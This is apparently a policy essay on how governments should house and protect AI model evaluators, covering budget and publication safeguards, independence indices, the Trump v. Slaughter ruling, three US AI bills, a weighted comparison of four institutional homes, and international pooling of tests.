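In 2010 Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, an unusually secure budget. The money comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so the bureau doesn't need a yearly vote in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half. A protected budget is therefore of little use if the agency's head doesn't want to spend it, and the legislature can still change the law that protects it.

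Governments often announce budgets that are not legally guaranteed. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June 2026 that a House draft would authorise $100 million a year for the US centre. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still vote the money each year. The UK institute's £60 million a year to 2029/30 is a ministry's plan, which a later Treasury could cut without changing any law. A compulsory levy on developers, at a rate set in law, would avoid the yearly vote.

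### Getting findings published

A 1990 US law requires a national assessment of climate change at least every four years. When George W. Bush's administration missed the deadline in 2004, environmental groups sued, and in 2007 a federal judge ordered the government to produce the report. In 2018 the first Trump administration published an assessment it plainly disliked, but did so on the day after Thanksgiving, when few Americans were reading the news. In April 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the scientists who were writing the next one.

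The deadline worked twice because it gave outsiders a definite date to wait for or sue over. Dismissing the authors was a more effective way to evade the requirement, because it stopped the report from being written. A law for AI evaluation would need to protect the work from its start, as well as the publication of its results.

An AI evaluator needs a legal right to begin a test without being asked. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without asking the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) for a forecast, and the OBR had no power to publish one on its own initiative. Parliament changed the law in 2024 so that the OBR can assess a major tax or spending measure even if the Treasury doesn't ask. The European Food Safety Authority can already begin its own assessments of food safety.

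The House Science Committee bill has a smaller version of the old OBR problem. If the commerce secretary studies whether the US centre should become an agency of the department, the secretary must send the study to Congress within 30 days, but can avoid the deadline by not doing the study.

A clause on withholding results should list the acceptable reasons, such as helping an attacker or revealing a trade secret, and explicitly exclude embarrassment. Like EFSA's law, it should prevent the main conclusion from being kept secret. The evaluator should mark what it has left out, and each decision to withhold should expire after perhaps six months unless a named official renews it in writing. Officials could still label too much as sensitive, so someone outside the ministry with a security clearance should check a sample.

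Conflict-of-interest rules deal with pressure from companies, but EFSA's experience shows that strict rules shrink the supply of experts. Outside reviewers can catch poor work that independence rules wouldn't prevent. They need a right to see the documents so that no agency can control what they read, as the NSA did when NIST's reviewers examined the encryption standard. They also need a reporting date that the head can't move.

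### Scoring the three bodies

In 2002 the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi published an index that scores clauses like these from 0 (no formal independence) to 1. He adapted it from scales economists had made for central banks. It has 21 questions in five groups: the head, the board, relations with government and parliament, money and organisation, and regulatory powers. Each answer has a fixed value. For example, a term of office of more than eight years scores 1, five years scores 0.6, and no fixed term scores 0. The overall score is the average of the five group averages.

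Gilardi designed the questions for regulators, such as those that set electricity prices or supervise banks. Eleven of them also make sense for the US centre, the UK institute and EFSA. The others concern regulatory powers, a board that only EFSA has, or duties that the US and UK bodies have only through a minister.

| Question | US centre | UK institute | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the head's term | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
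| Who appoints the head | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Rules on dismissal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Limits on renewal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head must be independent | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| *Average for the head* | *0.07* | *0.07* | *0.52* |
| Law states the body's independence | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Duties to the government | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| *Average for relations with government* | *0* | *0* | *0.84* |
| Source of money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
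| Who controls the budget | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Who decides the internal organisation | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Who controls staffing | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| *Average for money and organisation* | *0* | *0* | *0.54* |

The overall scores are:

EFSA: (0.52 + 0.84 + 0.54) ÷ 3 = 0.63

US centre and UK institute: (0.07 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.02

Some of these answers are judgement calls. EFSA gets half a point for staffing, for example, because it hires its own people but under pay rules that apply across the EU's institutions. EFSA only advises, so it would score 0 on regulatory powers. Including them would lower its total to about 0.47, but no reasonable change would close the gap with the other two.

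The index can be crude, as its scores for dismissal show. EFSA scores zero because its law lets the board remove the director without giving a reason. The two institutes score a third of a point because no law covers dismissal. Burns therefore counts as better protected from dismissal than EFSA's director.

The index also gives the American and British bodies the same score, although only one of them stopped publishing in 2026. None of its questions covers whether a body must publish its findings. This omission matters more for an evaluator than for a regulator, because companies learn of a regulator's decision when they have to obey it, while an evaluator's only product is what it reports.

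### Whether legal independence works in practice

In a 2007 study of 16 regulators in Western Europe, Martino Maggetti compared legal independence with independence in practice. He surveyed the agencies about matters such as how often they dealt with politicians, how far politicians influenced their budgets, and whether appointments were partisan. He found that strong legal protection was neither necessary for independence in practice nor sufficient to produce it. Some agencies were more independent than their legal protection suggested, and others were less so.

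Other conditions mattered in combination, including an agency's age, its membership of European regulatory networks, and the number of political actors who could block a change to the law governing it. Age puts AI institutes at a disadvantage, since the oldest is three. Networks may help them. The US centre's joint report with the UK institute on Kimi K3 came out despite the publication pause, though a finding about a Chinese model was also easy for the White House to accept.

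Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Shall the law set them free?* (2013), finding that agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice. They analysed a much larger group of regulators statistically and inferred political control from turnover among the agencies' heads. The two studies are compatible, because a law can make independence more likely without guaranteeing it in any one agency. But turnover is an imperfect measure, because a head who stays for ten years by avoiding conflict with ministers looks independent.

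It is also hard to tell whether strong laws keep agencies independent, since governments that mean to leave an agency alone may be the ones that write such laws. Koop and Hanretty's later study of competition authorities in 30 rich countries suggests that legal protection is worth having. More independent authorities did better work, as did those with more staff. Formal accountability to politicians made no measurable difference to quality.

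Politicians adapt to these laws too. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined more than 700 senior appointments at over 100 Western European regulators between 1996 and 2013. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job at agencies with more formal independence. A minister who can't instruct or dismiss an agency's head has more reason to appoint an ally. A law that restricts dismissal therefore needs to cover appointment too, or it may protect a loyalist from the next government.

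### What the US Constitution still allows

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ruled out the usual American way of protecting the head of an agency. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, whose five members served seven-year terms. The law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed two of them, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

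On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect commissioners of independent agencies from removal. The dissenters replied that the Constitution never mentions removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

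Congress almost certainly can't stop a president from dismissing the head of an AI regulator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), making binding rules for companies, judging cases against them and suing them in the government's name all count as executive power.

The decision left some possibilities open, but an AI evaluator could use few of them.

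**The Federal Reserve.** On the same day, the court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* that Lisa Cook could stay on the Fed's board while her lawsuit continued (Ballotpedia). The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the board's protection because of the bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. An AI agency has no comparable history to cite on either reading.

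**Bodies without executive power.** The court did not rule out protecting the head of an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". An evaluator arguably fits that description if it only tests models that companies lend it voluntarily and publishes the results. The argument would be much weaker if Congress let it demand models or fine companies that refuse. Congress may therefore have to choose between protecting the evaluator's head from dismissal and giving the evaluator compulsory access to models. It could also place a body that only reports in the legislative branch, as it did with the GAO, whose head the president can't dismiss.

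**Junior officials.** The ruling did not settle whether Congress may protect officials appointed by a cabinet member from dismissal. The head of the US centre is probably one of them. But the president can dismiss a commerce secretary who refuses to dismiss the centre's head, so this protection might only delay a removal. It is also uncertain whether ordinary civil servants, including the testers who sign the findings, will keep their job protection.

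Congress keeps its power over procedure. It can require the Senate to confirm the head. It can also put a board in charge and require a quorum, or a majority large enough to include members from both parties. These rules can leave an agency unable to act. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, couldn't decide cases for more than five years, until 2022, because it lacked a quorum. Such rules would be a poor fit for evaluators who have only ten days to test a model.

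Requiring the president to explain a dismissal is a simpler protection, but it is easy to ignore. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse in a department. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving that notice. A federal judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them, because Trump could then have given notice and dismissed them again.

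A duty to publish results is more durable than job protection for the agency's head. The duty applies to the agency, so a new head inherits the same deadline, and a court can enforce it without telling the president whom to employ. After *Slaughter*, an American law should rely mainly on clauses that protect the results.

### The three bills of late 2026

By early December, three bills to regulate advanced AI were before Congress or in draft. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (release carried by Targeted News Service).

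| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed first | Model must meet government standards |

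Because each regulator would exercise power over companies, courts applying *Slaughter* would probably strike down any clause protecting its head from being fired by the president. Senate confirmation is the main check left on who gets the job. The July version of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) omitted that check and gave most powers to a new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. An earlier draft would have made the US centre permanent under a director also chosen by the secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

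*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticised the July bill for never mentioning the US centre and doubted that a new office in the same department would do better. By then Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, had left too. A new office would have to recruit another small team from the same small pool of people.

The July bill regulated private verifiers more carefully than it did the official who would license them. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry. They could lose their licences if models they had verified proved inadequately protected, unless they had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. That exception gives verifiers a reason to report weaknesses even to a client. A separate yearly audit would check whether large developers followed their own safety plans. Neither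 the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, but this rule doesn't cover the auditor's interest in being rehired by the developer, which would choose the auditor and could pay for the work.

The same text blurred the line between assessing risk and deciding whether it is acceptable. It defined risk as acceptably controlled when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and verifiers would assess whether the largest developers met that test. A private firm would then make a political judgement, weighing new medicines against the chance of mass deaths.

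As published, the July bill required the under secretary to review every two years which companies the law covers, and to publish the decision with reasons. It also provided for standards that companies must meet when justifying redactions in their reports. Congress could apply both ideas to the government's own test results.

The campaign for the SAFE AI Act has likewise concentrated on companies. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises incident reports and greater transparency from developers but does not mention what the government would have to publish. Yet this bill relies most on government testers. Its evaluators would see models before companies used them, even internally, and the US centre could limit how fast a developer's models improve. If the White House could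 stop the centre's reports, it would control the main independent account of what those models can do.

The bill's timetable adds to the problem. Hashim and colleagues note that the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. The first orders would therefore have to rely on the testing the centre could already do, under whoever was running it at the time.

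## Choosing a home: a worked comparison for three governments

A government can use the record of these bodies to score each possible home on what an evaluator needs. It then gives each need a weight and checks how much the weights would have to change to alter the result. *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases* describes a similar method, called multi-criteria decision analysis, that British officials use to compare public projects. The method helps people who disagree find out whether they differ about the facts or about what matters most, but it can't settle the choice for them.

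### Scoring the four homes

The scores run from 1 (poor) to 5 (very good). They are judgements based on the record and do not appear in any published source. A reasonable reader could set many of them a point higher or lower.

| | Unit in an agency or ministry | Statutory body | Outside panel | University or contractor-run laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Model access | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
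| Independence from ministers | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Independence from industry | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Credibility abroad | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Speed | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Laboratories score highest on staff because contractors have the most freedom over pay and their employees can hold security clearances, although universities usually pay the least. Units score 3 because the UK institute hired over 100 technical staff with exceptions to normal pay and hiring rules, but the US centre's regular budget supports only about 20 specialists. A law can let a statutory body set its own pay, but EFSA still struggled to find experts. IARC borrows leading scientists for eight days at a time, which would be too short to run thousands of agent tests.

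Units score highest on model access because the American and British units have both tested models before release, though only by agreement. EFSA gets companies' data through licensing, and an AI body without a licensing system would have to ask companies for access. Los Alamos runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer, but Singapore's university institute gets no priority access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Panels score 1 because IARC relies on public evidence and the two international AI panels have no right to see unreleased models.

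Government units are the least independent of ministers. The White House removed a director and stopped the US centre's reports, and British ministers could do the same. EFSA's law requires publication and lets only the board dismiss the director, but governments nominate most of the board. IARC kept its glyphosate finding when Congress threatened its funding, though it has since lost senior scientists because of unpaid dues. Ministers would find it hard to edit an academic's paper, but they can end the contract.

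Units get 3 for independence from industry because the UK institute relied on OpenAI for access but still published an awkward finding about the company's GPT-6 Astra. EFSA also gets 3, because campaigners found financial conflicts among 46% of its experts in 2017 but it has since tightened its rules. IARC bars scientists with a relevant conflict from its working groups. Laboratories get 2 because academic teams often test models using free computing credits from the developer, and Los Alamos is a customer of OpenAI as well as a tester.

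IARC scores highest on credibility abroad because even governments that reject its findings have to respond to them. EFSA's opinions serve 27 countries, and its reputation among scientists and EU institutions has improved. Units get 3 because their records differ. Britain's then technology secretary said many countries wanted to learn from the UK institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But foreign readers have reason to doubt a US centre with orders to promote American dominance. Singapore's institute led all three joint tests, but the third didn't name the models tested.

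The homes differ most in speed. The UK institute published its findings on Mythos in six days. EFSA's public consultations can add seven weeks to an opinion, and IARC announces its meetings about a year ahead. A contractor-run laboratory has staff and computers ready, but academic grants like Canada's can't keep a team on call.

### Three governments, three sets of weights

The first government, like the United States, is home to the leading developers. The second, like Britain, has a strong institute but few such developers. The third is a mid-sized state with little leverage. Each government divides 100 points among the six criteria.

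| Criterion | Home of the developers | Strong institute, few developers | Mid-sized state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| Model access | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Independence from ministers | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Independence from industry | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Credibility abroad | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Speed | 10 | 20 | 10 |

A criterion's weight should reflect both its importance and how much the choice of home can change the result. The first government can pressure any developer, so an evaluator in almost any home would get models to test. The government's bigger problem is that it relies on the same companies for economic growth and may want reassuring findings.

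The second government gets access to models only while developers find its tests useful. It therefore needs skilled evaluators who can finish testing within a short access period. The third government would get little early access wherever it housed its evaluators, so access hardly affects its choice. Its skilled people are scarce, and many already work at universities. Its results will matter mainly if other countries use them.

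A home's total is the average of its scores, weighted by these points. For a statutory body in the first country:

(15×3 + 10×3 + 30×4 + 20×3 + 15×4 + 10×2) ÷ 100 = 3.35

| Home | Home of the developers | Strong institute, few developers | Mid-sized state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in an agency or ministry | 3.00 | **3.50** | 3.10 |
| Statutory body | **3.35** | 3.05 | 3.25 |
| Outside panel | 3.25 | 2.35 | 2.95 |
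| University or contractor-run laboratory | 2.95 | 3.10 | **3.30** |

Fairly small changes in the weights would reverse these rankings:

- **Home of the developers:** moving 8 points from independence from ministers to speed would put the unit first. Moving only 4 points from model access to credibility would put the panel first.
- **Strong institute, few developers:** moving 10 points from speed to independence from ministers would put the statutory body first.
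- **Mid-sized state:** moving 3 points from staff to credibility would put the statutory body first.

The second result is the firmest, and it supports leaving the UK institute in a ministry for as long as ministers let it publish. The Tony Blair Institute would prefer an arm's-length body without regulatory powers, because it thinks such powers would threaten the UK institute's standing as a trusted technical body. The third result is practically a tie, and cost could reasonably break it. A statutory body needs its own law, board and administration, while a university already has most of what a small team requires.

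The scores are as uncertain as the weights. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, an American statutory body with powers over companies probably couldn't protect its head from dismissal. Giving it 3 instead of 4 for independence from ministers would lower its total to 3.05, almost the same as the unit's.

### Setting a minimum score

In the first country, the panel comes a close second even though it can't test an unreleased model. Its high scores for credibility and independence offset this in the total, but they wouldn't help a minister who needs to know next week whether a model can attack hospitals. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* suggests setting an absolute minimum for each criterion and comparing only the options that meet them all.

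A minimum score of 2 rules out the panel as the sole home in all three countries. It would also rule out the existing US centre, whose record in 2026 deserves a 1 for independence from ministers. The unit's general score is 2 only because Britain's record is better.

If the minimum score on each criterion is 3, no home qualifies. The unit fails on independence from ministers, the statutory body on speed, and the laboratory on independence from industry. A government that won't accept any of these weaknesses has to divide the work between two or more homes.

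British policy allows this kind of scoring only for narrowing a long list of options. A government would still need to work out what the remaining options cost.

### Dividing the work

One design divides the work among three bodies. A measurement agency develops and publishes test methods. A security-cleared unit runs the tests that need access to secrets or unreleased models. An outside panel has the right to see the full results and comment on them in public.

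The United States has moved towards the first two parts without a plan for the whole design. NIST runs an open programme that measures how well models do useful tasks. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) is taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing, though the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The United States still has no outside panel.

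Each division has costs:

| Division | Delay | Duplication | Blurred responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods in a measurement agency | The testers may wait for a method when a new danger appears | Both bodies need engineers and models to try tests on | If a test misses a danger, each can blame the other |
| Sensitive tests in a cleared unit | Officials must clear staff, and remove secrets before sharing results | Two teams may ask a developer for the same access | Readers may take the public results for the whole finding |
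| Outside panel reviews results | Members need time to read and comment | The panel may want to repeat tests | Ministers may treat the panel's silence as approval |

A government can reduce the delay by choosing when the panel acts. If evaluators have a model for ten business days, as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5, a five-day review before publication would use up half that time. The panel could instead approve the general test plan in advance, receive the results when ministers do, and publish its comments within a month. It would have no power to delay the report. To keep responsibility clear, one named official in the cleared unit should sign each finding.

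The panel also needs protection from the people it checks. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, sets out terms for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators should keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and be free to say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. A panel that reads classified government results could use the same terms, but officials would need the power to remove genuine secrets. A law would also have to stop ministers from dismissing panel members, as the Trump administration dismissed contributors to the climate assessment.

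Adding such a panel to a government unit might raise the unit's scores for independence from ministers (2 to 3) and credibility (3 to 4), and lower its score for speed (5 to 4). Its totals for the three governments would then be 3.35, 3.55 and 3.35, matching the best single home in the first country and narrowly beating the best in the other two. None of its individual scores would be below 3. These scores are guesses, because no AI evaluator described here has a panel with a right to see all its results. The EU's scientific panel comes closest.

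The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a different division of responsibilities for the United States. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard for the most powerful models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. Under its plan, contractor-run laboratories would assess the models and cleared agencies would make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get models early. The government already clears cloud services for its own use in a similar way.

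According to the proposal, another assessor would take time and money, but this would be manageable because the laboratories already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Those contracts are also the proposal's weak point, because the laboratories would be checking part of their own sponsor. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which sponsors several of the named laboratories and would choose the assessors. The laboratories don't depend on developers for money, but one of them, the Software Engineering Institute, has worked with OpenAI employees on a paper about testing.

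Cavanaugh and Camilleri want private firms to do more of the testing in Britain. The UK institute would help set the requirements for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. This would give the institute a role that doesn't depend on early access to American models, but ministers would have to widen its remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff. The institute would also be setting standards for an industry it was helping to grow, a milder form of the conflict of interest that Congress ended at the Atomic Energy Commission.

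### Pooling tests between countries

Small states gain the most from sharing work. On the cost estimate used earlier for the US centre, $2 million a year pays for about four specialists. With two specialists assigned to each kind of danger, that team could cover two kinds. Five states that each spent $2 million separately might all cover the same two. If they pooled the $10 million, they could employ about 20 specialists and cover ten kinds.

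*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that national institutes could specialise. One might study the internal workings of models while another tests whether they help people with biology. But each country would then depend on its partners for the subjects it gave up, and errors in a specialist's method might go unnoticed. A second institute should repeat a sample of each specialist's tests.

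Other proposals are larger in scale. In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose a 36-month plan for a small coalition of middle powers to jointly own computers, data, models and evaluation tools. Shared ownership would prevent one member from controlling the tests, but developers would release several generations of models during those 36 months. Ho and colleagues describe an international AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. They doubt that the project could get enough access, or that its benefits would justify drawing safety researchers away from the leading companies.

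The international network of AI safety institutes is already a looser pool. It has ten members, including the EU, and completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But its members have not shared control of joint tests equally. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

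Kenya is an example of a country with little leverage. In the second exercise, its staff checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which only one other non-leading member did. But the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself in any test. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own.

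Adan and colleagues propose that every participant have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the exercise, and be free to publish. A mid-sized state should ask for these terms before it lends its experts. It should also ask for computing time that continues after the exercise, so that it can repeat its tests on the next model.

American participation is uncertain, so the network's other members can't plan on it. Adan and colleagues record only that the United States missed the third joint testing exercise, and in July 2026 it was still a member and published a joint report with Britain on Kimi K3. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) therefore probably goes too far in describing the country as having withdrawn from joint testing, leaving the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal".

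In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, a writer who holds a Google fellowship warns that competing national standards could leave companies facing overlapping tests. The writer thinks London is the best place for an independent appraisal in the next AI crisis. The UK institute has the staff for this, but the White House's request to withhold models from it would have blocked a London-based pool too. A pool without American support should therefore concentrate on models that anyone can download. The best of these are roughly half a year behind the leading models in hacking, so the pool could warn its members about dangers that are about to become widely available, but not about the newest ones.

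### Warning signs to check each year

A home that suits a government today may stop working under the next minister. A parliamentary committee or audit office could check for four signs of this every year, using figures that the law requires the evaluator to supply.

| Sign | What to count | US centre, late 2026 | UK institute, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports withheld | Tests finished and reports published | Has stopped publishing | Still publishes, but gives no total of finished tests |
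| Posts left vacant | Months without a permanent head | At least four | None; its director is in post |
| Access refused | Major models not available before release | None made public | At least one, Mythos 5.1 |
| Findings that never displease anyone | Findings a developer or minister would have preferred to keep quiet | Public reports since June cover only Chinese models | Results on GPT-6 Astra; its own July incident |

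One warning sign may have an innocent explanation. An evaluator can withhold a report to protect the public, and a good director may take months to find. A second warning sign makes such explanations less likely. The US centre lost its permanent head and stopped publishing reports within two months.

The count of refusals should include models that arrived too late or with their safeguards still on. Otherwise a developer could improve the figures by handing over a restricted version the day before release.

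The last sign is the hardest to judge, because evaluators do some of their most useful work in private. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all were fixed before release. The yearly check should therefore include confidential findings, which a few cleared members could read.

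OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the US centre more money and backing, according to ABC News. The company may simply value competent testers, but it may also support the centre because the centre rarely criticises it. A committee deciding on the budget should therefore ask when the centre last published something OpenAI disliked.
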